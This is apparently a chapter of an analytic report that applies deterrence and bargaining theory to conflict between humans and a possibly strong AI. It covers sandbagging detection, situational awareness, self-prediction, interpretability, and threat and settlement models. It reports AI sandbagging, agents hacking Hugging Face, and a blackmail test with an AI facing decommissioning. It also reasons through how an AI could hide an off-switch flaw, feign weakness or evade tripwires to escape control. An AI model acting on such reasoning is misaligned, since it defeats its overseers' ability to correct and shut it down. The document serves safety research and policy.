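Evaluators may not need to detect that a model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) if they can train it to perform at its best. Deterrence depends on what the system can do, whatever the reason for its low score. A training method that also raises the scores of models that aren't sandbagging is therefore poor at detecting sandbagging, but it may still measure ability well.

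The results with password-locked models are encouraging. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. In the AISI game, one demonstration of a task was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance on it.

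Training can also teach a model new skills. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that training on one demonstration raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached almost 100 per cent after a single demonstration because the opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves. Such gains may overstate what a model could do before the training.

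A more serious limit is that someone has to provide correct demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, they often recovered much less of the hidden ability. If a system could do something that no human or trusted model can, nobody would be able to write the demonstrations.

Evaluators could then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever succeeds. This requires evaluators to recognise success and the model to succeed occasionally. In 640 attempts, a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries will almost certainly succeed at least once, but the chance is only about 6 per cent for a model that succeeds once in ten thousand. Greenblatt and colleagues saw this problem in mathematics, where the locked model began with so few correct answers that the training had little to strengthen.

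Jang and colleagues showed that models trained to underperform could keep their scores low throughout reinforcement learning. But training on correct demonstrations restored the hidden ability within about 100 steps on coding tasks and 10 on biology questions. The models were fairly small and discussed their underperformance in their reasoning, and monitoring programs detected it.

Evaluators must also choose the right task to train on. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training a model to unlock one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. But Taylor and colleagues found that training Oak on other tasks did not reveal its hacking ability. Evaluators looking for a hidden ability to disable an off-switch might therefore need to train the model on a realistic version of that task, using a correct demonstration of how to do it.

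Training also takes time. The blue team ran out of time before training any model on the hacking exercises, so it never got the result that would probably have exposed Oak. Outside testers may be unable to train a model unless its developer allows it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests that rely only on a model's answers, and calls for access to the model's internals.

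## What an AI system can find out about human defences

Humans struggle to measure an AI system's abilities. The third premise of the argument is that the system can assess human defences more easily, because it can draw up an inventory of them. A complete inventory would cover which defences exist, whether they work and whether anyone would use them. A system can learn which defences exist partly by reading, but reading is a poor guide to the other two.

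### Published, internal, secret and undecided defences

An AI system can most easily learn about the defences that people publish, such as laws, research papers and company safety policies. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, for example, has sections on securing models, limiting their misuse and tracking their stealth abilities. In an earlier revision, Google DeepMind (2025) addressed models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. A model trained on these documents could know which abilities its developer watches for. But knowing that a defence exists isn't enough to beat it, just as the Soviets knew that the United States had 41 missile submarines but still had to find them.

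A company's internal code and procedures are harder to learn about. The company may announce that it monitors its models without saying what sets off an alarm, how quickly anyone responds or who can order a shutdown. An AI agent that works on the company's own software might see some of this and have to guess the rest. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), concluded that the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 mainly wanted to understand how a program scored their test, and that the agents were partly wrong about how it did so.

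Governments and companies can keep other defences off computers entirely. A plan to cut the power to a data centre could exist only on paper and in the heads of a few engineers, and rely on a switch that somebody has to pull by hand. A system might still learn of the plan from a careless email, much as the Soviets learned from a spy ring how well the Americans could track their submarines. Amrom Katz remarked that Cold War analysts had never found anything that was successfully hidden from them. By definition, the same is true of an AI system looking for human defences, so it could never be sure that it had found them all.

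Human resolve may not exist yet when an AI system tries to assess it. A company might have to decide whether to shut down its most profitable system on ambiguous evidence, and the people responsible may not know what they would do until it happens. A system that had read a great deal of history might predict their decision better than they could, but it would still have only a probability, and the outcome might depend on who happened to be on duty.

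So no system could complete the inventory. But the argument about deterrence requires only that an AI system knows human defences much better than humans know its abilities. That depends partly on how well the system understands its own position.

### Situational awareness

An AI system could know every published safety policy and still gain little if it did not realise which ones applied to it. Recognising this takes situational awareness, which researchers define as a model's ability to access and apply knowledge of itself and its circumstances. Rudolf Laine and colleagues created the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024 to measure this ability. They distinguished three components, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes as self-knowledge, inferences about the situation, and actions that fit both. For example, a model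 might know which company built it, work out from its files that it is running on that company's servers, and behave differently as a result.

The same review rates the evidence on several properties that could help an AI system escape human control, including situational awareness, and rates none above "weakly plausible". The ratings reflect the quality of the studies as well as their findings, so they do not show that models lack these properties. The review covers only studies found by August 2025.

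Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the ability more directly. Eleven of their tests check whether a model can reason about itself, its environment and its deployment to achieve a goal, and five check whether it can get around oversight. They argue that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means secretly working against its developers. The models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed three of the eleven tests and two of the five. They found no concerning level of either ability.

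None of those models is newer than 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. A model that recognises the tests might also deliberately underperform on them.

Some kinds of self-knowledge matter much more than others. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a newer set of tests, notes that a person need not know how many bones they have, but should know that they can't fly to Mars. It distinguishes a model's knowledge of its own limits from its ability to recognise whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. A system planning to resist humans would need both abilities.

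### Traps and old information

Models are still imperfect at recognising tests, and humans can exploit this by staging opportunities for them to misbehave. Suppose a system finds ten apparent ways to escape its restrictions, one real and nine planted by its developers as traps. If it judges each one correctly 90% of the time, it has a 0.9 chance of recognising the real opening and will mistake an average of 0.9 traps for real ones. An opening that looks real to it is therefore as likely as not to be a trap. The system could investigate further, but doing so might set off an alarm.

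A system's knowledge can also be out of date, because its training data stop at some point. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. A model whose training data ended in the summer of 2025 would know only the first two, which came before the company's fuller protocols on models that interfere with shutdown. With internet access it could look up the current version, but not an unannounced repair that security staff had made to a weakness the week before.

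An AI system can miss even published information. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 for a list of unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model described five problems as open although other people had already published solutions. Mathematicians want others to hear about their solutions. Human defenders can keep their defences secret, so they should be able to prevent a system from finding out about them for longer.

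### How well models predict their own success

Before attacking, a system would have to judge whether its own abilities were good enough. Several groups have tested this kind of judgement by asking models to estimate their chance of success at a task before they attempt it.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models from three families 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

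In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 if the model completed a programming task and cost it $1 if it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, and one that perfectly predicted which tasks it could complete would earn $4.50. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at much the same rate and roughly broke even. The models' choices were approximately rational given their own estimates of their chances of success, so most of their mistakes came from inaccurate estimates.

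The researchers made the models answer without reasoning first, which might have hurt their judgement. But in a third experiment, on longer software tasks, models that could reason were no better at predicting whether they would succeed. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked.

The mismatch was far larger when Khaitan and colleagues tested Sol Ultra, a leading model, on unsolved problems. They asked it to pick 100 conjectures it thought it had at least an even chance of settling in one or two sessions, and to give a probability for each. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 61.7 per cent, which implies about 54 solutions. Copies of the model worked on the list for nearly three weeks and solved nine, or 10.3 per cent.

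One way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between each probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) and average the results. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and anyone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Sol Ultra scored 0.351, so it would have done better by answering 50 per cent every time. Its ranking of the problems was more useful, since it solved 4 of the 17 that it rated at 75 per cent or higher but only 5 of the other 70.

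Letting the model choose the problems probably made it look worse, because anyone who picks the tasks that seem easiest tends to pick ones whose difficulty they have underestimated. But a system planning an attack would choose the same way when it compared many plans and picked the most promising one.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared predictions with results on practical computer tasks, such as configuring a server or repairing software. They ran every task 32 times with each of three models. One of them, GLM-5.2, is among the strongest models that anyone can download, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device.

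| Model | Success on easier set | Overestimate | Success on harder set | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

The strongest model was the least overconfident, but it also had less room for error, since it succeeded 73 per cent of the time and could overestimate by at most 27 points. Barkan and colleagues found no general improvement in newer and larger models, except among the Claude models. The difficulty of the task may matter as much as the model. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that eleven models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Overcoming human defences would presumably be hard, and the system would have had little chance to practise.

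A system can also be wrong about whether it has succeeded. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in one of 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful. A system with that flaw might wrongly judge that it had disabled its off-switch. GLM-5.2 was better at recognising success but still unreliable. It was given 32 of the smaller model's attempts at each of the easier tasks. For 85 per cent of the tasks, at least one attempt had succeeded, but GLM-5.2 picked out a successful attempt for only 64.6 per cent.

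Barkan and colleagues think that poor self-knowledge limits the risk from current models, because a failed cyberattack can lead to detection. They warn that models could quickly get better at judging their own abilities. But overconfidence can also weaken deterrence, since a system that overrates its chances may attempt an attack it would otherwise have avoided.

### Rerunning, altering and reading a system

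American planners could not put the Soviet leadership through the same crisis twice. At best, they could run wargames in which other people played the Soviets. AI developers can run the system itself from the same starting point thousands of times, and it has no memory of earlier runs unless they give it one.

Repeated runs can reveal abilities that a single attempt would miss. Qwen3.5-9B solved 42 per cent of the easier tasks on an average attempt, but solved 85 per cent of them at least once in 32 attempts. If a behaviour never appears in *n* independent runs, testers can also be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*, so a thousand such runs suggest a rate below 0.3 per cent. The estimate applies only to the situation tested, and a widely used system will meet many others.

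Developers can also change one detail of a situation and see how the model's internal activity changes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using a message from a user whose pain had gone after a dose of Tylenol. When the dose was 1,000 milligrams, the model's internal activity pointed to words such as "safe". When it was 8,000, an overdose, the words included "unsafe" and "dangerous". These words appeared while the model was still reading the message.

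The researchers, who work on Anthropic's models, call their method the Jacobian lens. At each stage of processing, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers. The researchers measured how a small change in those numbers would alter the model's tendency to produce each word in its vocabulary, immediately or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts. When applied to a new text, the lens gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to produce, even if it never produces them.

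The model seems to use these words in its calculations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the model's internal activity before it answered 8. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens on a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 discovers that an executive who plans to decommission it is having an affair. The lens picked up "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". In 180 ordinary runs the model never attempted blackmail, which by the rule above suggests a rate below about 1.7 per cent. When the researchers removed the patterns associated with recognising a test, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71 per cent to 3 per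 cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7 per cent. Simply repeating the original test would therefore have given false reassurance. In most of the altered runs the model still refused, giving ethical reasons.

The lens does not give a full list of what the model can do. It typically finds about 25 of these word patterns active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity. It works best for concepts with a one-word name, and it does not show how the concepts fit together. The model can also use well-practised skills without these patterns. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while a model was reading a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

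More fundamentally, the lens shows only what a model is processing at a given moment. If the model is doing arithmetic, the lens does not show whether it could write a computer virus. To find out, researchers would have to give it a relevant task, and they can overlook tasks just as ordinary testers do. Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens useful for monitoring but do not claim it is sufficient.

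Anthropic has published the method and its code, so future models may read about them. Knowing about the lens might not be enough to help a model evade it. When the researchers told a model not to think about something, the idea still appeared much more strongly than if they had never mentioned it. A model rewarded in training for hiding such signs might learn better control.

### Who knows what

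The nuclear comparison suggests a contest between two parties, each trying to learn about the other. With AI, the system's knowledge of itself matters too, and humans may know some things about the system that it does not.

| Kind of knowledge | Easier to learn | Harder to learn | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans about the AI system | How it behaves in a situation they can repeat; part of what it is processing at the time | The full range of its abilities; how it would fare in a real conflict | The AI, if it knows of an ability that humans have missed; humans, in situations they can reproduce |
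| The AI system about humans | Laws, research and published safety policies | Alarm settings, secret or physical defences, and whether an opening is a trap | The AI on published defences; humans on what they keep secret; neither on decisions humans have yet to make |
| The AI system about itself | Which of several tasks it is more likely to complete | Its actual chance of success at something hard and new | Often humans, who can test it many times and record the results |

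The human advantages depend on holding a copy of the system and having time to study it. If the system copied itself to outside computers and went on learning there, tests of the original would gradually become less informative about the copy. With enough computers, the system could also practise on copies of human defences, and so learn about its own abilities through testing, as humans now learn about them.

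## How hidden strength changes the deterrence calculation

Humans and an AI system each know things that the other does not. If each knew exactly how strong the other was, they would have little reason to fight, because a war would destroy part of what they both want and they could divide it undamaged instead. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) makes this argument about states, and Goldstein applies it to humans and AI. The numbers in the calculations are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real AI system.

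### When both sides know the odds

Assume that everything in dispute, such as control of computers, energy and money, is a single prize worth 1. If the two sides fight, humans win with probability *p*. (In the deterrence inequality, *p* instead stood for the chance that the threatening side carries out its threat.) The war destroys a share *d* of the prize, and the winner takes the rest. War is therefore worth *p*(1 − *d*) to humans and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to the AI.

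Humans should settle if they get at least *p*(1 − *d*). The AI should settle if it keeps at least (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which leaves humans at most 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Between these limits lies the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, war is worth 0.4 to each side. Humans accept any share from 0.4 upwards, and the AI accepts any settlement that leaves humans up to 0.6. (Goldstein's paper misprints the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which in this example would shrink the range to a single point.)

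The range is always *d* wide, however strong the AI is. If the humans' chance of winning falls to 0.3, the range moves down to between 0.24 and 0.44. Strength alone therefore does not cause war in this model. A strong AI gets a larger share without fighting, as long as humans know that it is strong.

The argument assumes that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over, that neither prefers to take risks, and that each trusts the other to keep the bargain. An AI that is growing stronger would struggle to make a believable promise not to demand more later. Goldstein thinks this could cause a war even if humans could measure the AI's strength perfectly, so better measurement would solve only part of the problem.

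### When they disagree about the odds

Now suppose humans put their own chance of winning at *h*, while the AI puts the humans' chance at *a*. Humans insist on at least *h*(1 − *d*). The AI will leave them at most 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*), which is the same as *d* + *a*(1 − *d*). No settlement satisfies both if the first amount is larger than the second, which happens when

*h* − *a* > *d* / (1 − *d*).

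With *d* = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.25. If humans put their chance of winning at 0.65 and the AI puts the humans' chance at 0.35, humans want a share of at least 0.52 and the AI will leave them no more than 0.48, so they cannot settle. Disagreement prevents a settlement only when each side rates its own chances higher than the other side does. If the two estimates were reversed, humans would accept 0.28 and the AI would leave them up to 0.72, so both sides would accept any share in that range.

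How much disagreement peace can survive depends on how destructive the war would be.

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Gap in estimates above which no settlement is possible |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.67 |
| 50% or more | None, since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1 |

A nuclear war between the superpowers belongs in the last row. Even if American and Soviet leaders had disagreed completely about who would win, both would still have preferred many possible settlements to fighting. A conflict with an AI system might destroy much less, for example if it took place mainly on computer networks. A modest disagreement about who would win could then rule out a settlement.

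Fearon's historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even, provided Japan attacked at once. If "almost certain" means a probability of 0.95, the two sides' estimates of Russia's chance of winning differed by 0.45. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about its own largely untested army. It offered compromises, which the Russians refused because they did not believe Japan would dare to fight.

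Japan could not correct Russia's low estimate of the Japanese army by talking. Russia would have had no reason to believe a boast about the army's quality, and an explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia counter the plan. An AI system that had studied human defences and knew about an ability its evaluators had missed would be in much the same position.

If a party can get a better deal just by claiming to be strong, a weak party will make the claim too, so the listener learns nothing from it. On 18 July 1914 the German foreign secretary wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Fearon argues that a party can make its claims credible by doing something a weaker party would not risk, such as mobilising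 troops, but these actions can themselves bring on a war.

### Would humans and an AI disagree?

Goldstein expects the odds in a conflict between humans and AI to be unusually hard to estimate. He argues that test scores do not translate into chances of victory, that researchers have little insight into how a trained system will pursue its goals, and that systems can behave surprisingly in situations unlike those they were trained on. The war might also be a struggle over information and large parts of the internet, and such struggles have few precedents. The two sides would be vulnerable to different weapons and would never have fought before, whereas rival states have often fought over the same territory. The AI would also make decisions far faster than people can, with unpredictable effects on the outcome.

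These are all reasons for uncertainty, but two uncertain parties can still agree on the odds. If humans and the AI both put the humans' chance of winning at one half because neither has any idea, their uncertainty does not narrow the bargaining range. Goldstein recognises this and gives three further reasons why their estimates might differ.

One reason the two sides' estimates might differ is that an AI might analyse the same evidence differently, though the difference would not necessarily make war more likely. Fearon would also count this as a limit on rationality, since he holds that two perfectly rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate. It does not fit Goldstein's analysis, which he presents as a case in which war can break out even if both sides play their best strategy. Real humans and AI systems could still differ in this way.

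Goldstein's second reason is that humans may be overconfident. People who assume that AI systems will always be docile may in effect put their own chance of victory at 1. They would then demand at least 0.8 of the prize, and the AI would agree only if it thought the humans' chance was at least 0.75. This overconfidence is therefore more dangerous when the AI is stronger.

Bluffing can also undermine deterrence, even between perfectly rational parties. Goldstein expects bluffs to matter more than usual because humans would have so little else to judge an AI by.

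### Gambling on a weak opponent

Perfectly rational humans who know they are uncertain about the AI's strength might still choose to risk a war. Suppose the AI is either weak or strong, and only the AI knows which. War would again destroy a fifth of the prize.

| | Weak AI | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Humans' chance of winning | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Value of war to humans | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Value of war to the AI | 0.24 | 0.56 |
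| Largest human share the AI will accept | 0.76 | 0.44 |

Humans make a single demand, and war follows if the AI refuses it. A demand for 0.44 is safe because either kind of AI will accept it. A demand for 0.76 succeeds only against the weak one. Let *b* be the humans' belief that the AI is weak. The larger demand is then worth

0.76*b* + 0.24(1 − *b*) = 0.24 + 0.52*b*,

which is more than 0.44 once *b* exceeds about 0.38. At a belief of 0.5, the larger demand is worth 0.50 on average, and humans who make it run an even chance of war. At a belief of 0.4, it is worth 0.448. Humans who wanted only the highest average return would accept a 60 per cent chance of war for an extra 0.008 of the prize.

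Baliga and Sjöström's (2024) survey of the theory, *Causes of War*, calls this a risk-reward trade-off. The model gives only a probability of war because the result depends on a fact that humans cannot see. *War Is in the Error Term* argues more generally that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. It compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin came up heads.

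After a refusal, humans could make a smaller demand instead of going to war. But a weak AI that expected this would refuse the first demand too, since it would get 0.56 by waiting and only 0.24 by accepting. Humans would then learn nothing from a refusal.

A mediator might do better, depending on what the AI is hiding. Baliga and Sjöström show that if both sides know the odds of winning and are unsure only about each other's costs of fighting, a mediator can always keep the peace by proposing to divide the prize according to those odds. When one side's strength is secret, there may be no procedure that guarantees peace, even if both sides can sign a binding treaty. A strong AI will accept only a settlement that leaves humans no more than 0.44. If it can get that settlement without risking war, a weak AI will claim to be strong and get the same. Going to war is worth 0.24 + 0.32*b* to humans,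 so once *b*, their probability that the AI is weak, exceeds 62.5 per cent, they would rather fight than accept 0.44.

Hidden capability is therefore a harder problem than hidden resolve, at least in this model. A mediator can reduce the danger by offering a larger share only to an AI that also accepts some risk of war, which discourages a weak AI from pretending to be strong. If humans are 80 per cent sure that the AI is weak, Baliga and Sjöström's method gives a chance of war of at least 5 per cent with these numbers, compared with 20 per cent if humans demand 0.76. But humans would get less on average from the mediator's arrangement, so they might prefer to make the demand if they could.

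### How large a threat has to be

A threat works differently from an offer to divide a prize. Suppose an AI is considering a challenge, such as copying itself to computers that humans do not control. It succeeds with probability *s* and gains *G*. If it fails, humans impose a penalty *F*. If it does nothing, it keeps the status quo, which is worth *Q* to it. Challenging is worth *sG* − (1 − *s*)*F* on average, so the AI will hold back if

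*F* ≥ (*sG* − *Q*) / (1 − *s*).

This is the earlier deterrence inequality, with 1 − *s* as the chance that humans carry out the threat and *sG* − *Q* as the AI's expected gain compared with not acting. The table uses *G* = 1 and *Q* = 0.2.

| AI's chance of success | Smallest penalty that deters it | Extra penalty needed if its true chance is 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
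| 0.7 | 1.67 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 15 | No penalty is enough |

The penalty needed to deter an AI grows faster and faster as the AI gets stronger, because strength affects both its expected gain and its risk of punishment. An error of 0.05 in estimating strength hardly matters with a weak AI, but with a strong one it can more than double the penalty that humans need to threaten. If humans overestimate the AI, they threaten more than they need to, but if they underestimate it, the threat fails.

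Penalties as large as 7 or 15 may not exist. If permanent shutdown is no worse for an AI than having nothing, *F* is zero on this scale. The threat then deters only a system whose chance of success is below 0.2, because the status quo is worth more to that system than the expected value of an attempt. To make a stronger threat, humans would have to find something the AI considers worse than having nothing, perhaps a successor trained to undo its work.

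Humans can also make a challenge less attractive by improving their defences or giving the AI more to lose. Better defences that cut the AI's chance of success from 0.95 to 0.9 reduce the required penalty from 15 to 7. If the AI has more to lose, so that *Q* rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the penalty needed at *s* = 0.7 falls from 1.67 to 0.67.

Humans who base their threatened penalty on a system's average expected strength may learn of their mistake only when the system challenges them. Suppose they think there is an 80 per cent chance that a system has *s* = 0.3 and a 20 per cent chance that it has *s* = 0.7. The average is 0.38, and a penalty of 0.29 would deter a system of that strength. This penalty also deters the weaker system, but the stronger one goes ahead because deterring it would take a penalty of 1.67. Humans expected to defeat 62 per cent of challenges, but they defeat only 30 per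 cent because all the challenges come from the stronger system.

A long record of obedience can mislead humans. If a hundred weak AI systems obey, humans learn that their threat deters weak systems, but not whether it would deter a strong one.

Baliga and Sjöström use similar reasoning to explain why political leaders often become gloomier just before war. A leader who chooses to fight and then learns that the opponent also wants to fight gains evidence that the opponent is strong.

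### Why a strong AI might look weak

In Fearon's model, a strong party usually wants its opponent to know that it is strong. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) explains why it may not, beginning with the Chinese intervention in Korea. In the autumn of 1950, China wanted to stop American forces from advancing through North Korea. It issued warnings but made no visible preparations for war, while moving more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea with orders to stand motionless if an aircraft passed overhead. In late November, the American command estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese troops faced over 440,000 United Nations troops. General Douglas MacArthur then launched an offensive, which the Chinese decisively defeated.

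An open mobilisation might have deterred the Americans. But if it had failed, they could have bombed the Chinese columns on the road and sent more forces of their own. By hiding its mobilisation, China gave up some chance of deterrence to improve its chances in a war.

Slantchev builds this choice into a model. One side knows its own strength and makes a demand. The other can accept, or refuse and then decide whether to make extra preparations for war, which are worthwhile only against a strong opponent. A large demand reveals strength and prompts those preparations. A strong side therefore sometimes makes the same modest demand as a weak one, accepting a worse bargain for the chance to fight an unprepared opponent. Slantchev calls this "sandbagging", a term AI researchers also use.

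In this model, a strong AI sometimes makes a modest demand to appear weak, so humans who see one cannot conclude that the AI is weak. Suppose humans initially see a 50 per cent chance that the AI is strong, and would pay for extra defences if they put that chance above 25 per cent. A strong AI would then feign weakness a third of the time. After a modest demand, humans would put the chance at exactly 25 per cent, just too low to make them prepare. If cheaper defences led them to prepare at anything above 10 per cent, a strong AI would feign weakness only one time in nine. Cheap precautions therefore protect humans and reduce the incentive to deceive them.

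An AI could also gain by hiding an ability that humans would counter. Suppose the strong AI in the earlier example, which wins with probability 0.7, owes its advantage to a flaw in its off-switch. If it demonstrates the flaw, engineers will fix it and the AI's chance of winning will fall to 0.5. Humans can then demand 0.6 and leave it 0.4. If it says nothing, humans who believe it is weak will demand 0.76. It will refuse and fight, getting 0.56 on average, which is more than the 0.4 it would get by revealing the flaw and settling peacefully.

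War is worth only 0.24 to the humans. They would get 0.44 by settling if they could credibly promise to leave the broken off-switch unrepaired, but the AI has no reason to believe they would keep that promise once they knew about the flaw.

If humans restrict or shut down strong AI systems, a weak AI has reason to prove that it is weak. But a strong AI could deliberately fail the same tests and make the same claim to be harmless. Humans may therefore treat weak systems as dangerous even if no system has lied to them.

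Whether an AI has reason to exaggerate or hide its strength depends on how humans respond to strong systems. Concessions give a weak AI a reason to bluff, while new defences give a strong one a reason to hide its capabilities.

### If the AI knows the odds

An AI that knows its own strength would avoid fights it was likely to lose, so it would start fewer wars and be more likely to win the ones it started. In the example with two kinds of AI, the weak one never fights. But humans may still demand too much from the strong one, and then they fight with a 0.3 chance of winning instead of the average chance they had in mind.

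An AI may not know its odds either. In tests, models usually overestimated their chances on difficult tasks. In the threat formula, *s* is the AI's own estimate of its chance of success. If the true chance is 0.3 but the AI believes it is 0.6, the penalty needed to deter it rises from 0.14 to 1. Humans who measured only its real ability, even perfectly, would threaten too small a penalty. They would also need to measure what the AI believes about its ability.

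Uncertainty about human defences would not by itself make an AI cautious if the AI cares only about its average result. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to face a strong defence, which it would beat 10 per cent of the time, and a weak one, which it would beat 90 per cent of the time. Its overall chance of success is 50 per cent, so a penalty of 0.6 deters it, just as it would if the AI knew its chance was 50 per cent. Decoys and hidden defences deter it because they lower its chance of success.

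Risk aversion is more helpful. Fearon points out that it widens the bargaining range, because a certain share becomes more attractive than a gamble with the same average payoff. Suppose the AI values a share of the prize at the square root of its size, so that doubling its share less than doubles its satisfaction. It would then accept a certain 0.2 of the prize in place of an even chance of winning 0.8, whereas a risk-neutral AI would want 0.4. Humans could keep up to 0.8 of the prize without a war. But nobody has shown that advanced AI systems will be risk-averse, and humans may be unable to tell whether a particular one is.

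An uncertain AI might also wait and gather information. That would prevent a war today, but if the AI grows stronger or learns about human defences while it waits, the same threat may not deter it later.

### If humans assume the worst

Humans could avoid gambling that the AI is weak by always treating it as strong. Slantchev notes that a party can always secure peace by demanding only what even the strongest opponent would accept, but that this usually means conceding more than necessary. In the example, the safe demand is 0.44. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the AI is weak, humans who always make this demand get about a third less on average than those who ask for 0.76. Some people would gladly accept that loss to avoid a 20 per cent chance of war, but companies competing with one another might not.

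The penalty needed for a worst-case threat is harder to calculate against an AI than it was for McNamara, because humans have no obvious upper limit on the AI's strength to plan against. In the threat formula, raising the AI's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the required penalty from 7 to 79. If humans have no upper estimate of the AI's strength, they can't put a limit on the required penalty, so they can't be certain that any threat will work.

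Humans could instead restrict or shut down every system that might be strong. They wouldn't need to deter a system that really is off, but they would lose whatever it could have done for them. If an AI that is still running expects to lose its position whatever it does, *Q* falls from 0.2 to zero, and the penalty needed to deter a weak AI with *s* = 0.3 rises from 0.14 to 0.43. A threatened penalty of 0.2, which was enough before, would no longer deter it, so treating a harmless system as dangerous could provoke it to challenge humans.

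The safest way to plan for the worst case is therefore to build better defences. These lower the AI's chance of success without giving it less to lose, and they benefit humans whether the AI is weak or strong. They still cost money, as the missile gap showed, and humans might spend it on the wrong defence.

### Which human secrets deter

Humans also have hidden strengths. Suppose they place hidden alarms, called tripwires, in a computer network. These reduce an AI's chance of escaping from 0.7 to 0.5 if it doesn't know where they are. Humans also threaten a penalty of 1. The result depends on how much the AI has found out about the tripwires.

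| What the AI knows | Chance of escape it expects | Its real chance | Penalty needed | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That the tripwires exist, and where | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.67 | Challenges |
| That they exist, but not where | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | Holds back |
| Nothing | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.67 | Challenges |

The tripwires deter the AI only in the middle row, where it knows about them but cannot avoid them. Missile submarines deterred attacks in the same way. In the last row, humans are more likely to catch the AI, but they have not prevented the challenge. Slantchev describes a similar trade-off for secret military alliances, where an enemy that doesn't know about an ally isn't deterred by it but also doesn't prepare to fight it.

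A penalty cannot deter an AI that doesn't know about it, just as the Soviet Perimeter system could not deter anyone who didn't know it existed. Humans should therefore publish the penalty and the conditions that trigger it, unless doing so would show the AI how to evade them.

Secrecy can also help humans whose defences are poor. An AI that knows its chance of success is 0.9 needs a penalty of 7 to deter it, but if it thinks the defence might be strong and puts its chance at 0.5, a penalty of 0.6 is enough. Baliga and Sjöström make a related point about states that refuse arms inspections. Such a state may deter its enemies without causing the alarm that openly having the weapons would cause among states that only want to feel safe.

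Humans have every reason to reveal a strong defence if it would still work after being disclosed, so an AI may take their silence as evidence that their defence is weak. The AI could be wrong, because some strong defences work only while they are secret.

An AI may think that humans who announce hidden tripwires are bluffing, which is the same problem the Japanese faced in 1904. Humans could make the claim more believable by revealing some tripwires they have already replaced. But Slantchev argues that open political debate makes it hard for a democracy to hide how far it is willing to go. Engineers can hide where an alarm is more easily than a government can hide its reluctance to shut down a system that much of the economy depends on.

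## Whether AI capability can be counted or inspected

To count AI capability as the superpowers counted missiles, people would need an equivalent of the launcher that is easy to see, essential, and closely tied to what a system can do. The best candidate is the compute used to train or run a model.

### Compute thresholds

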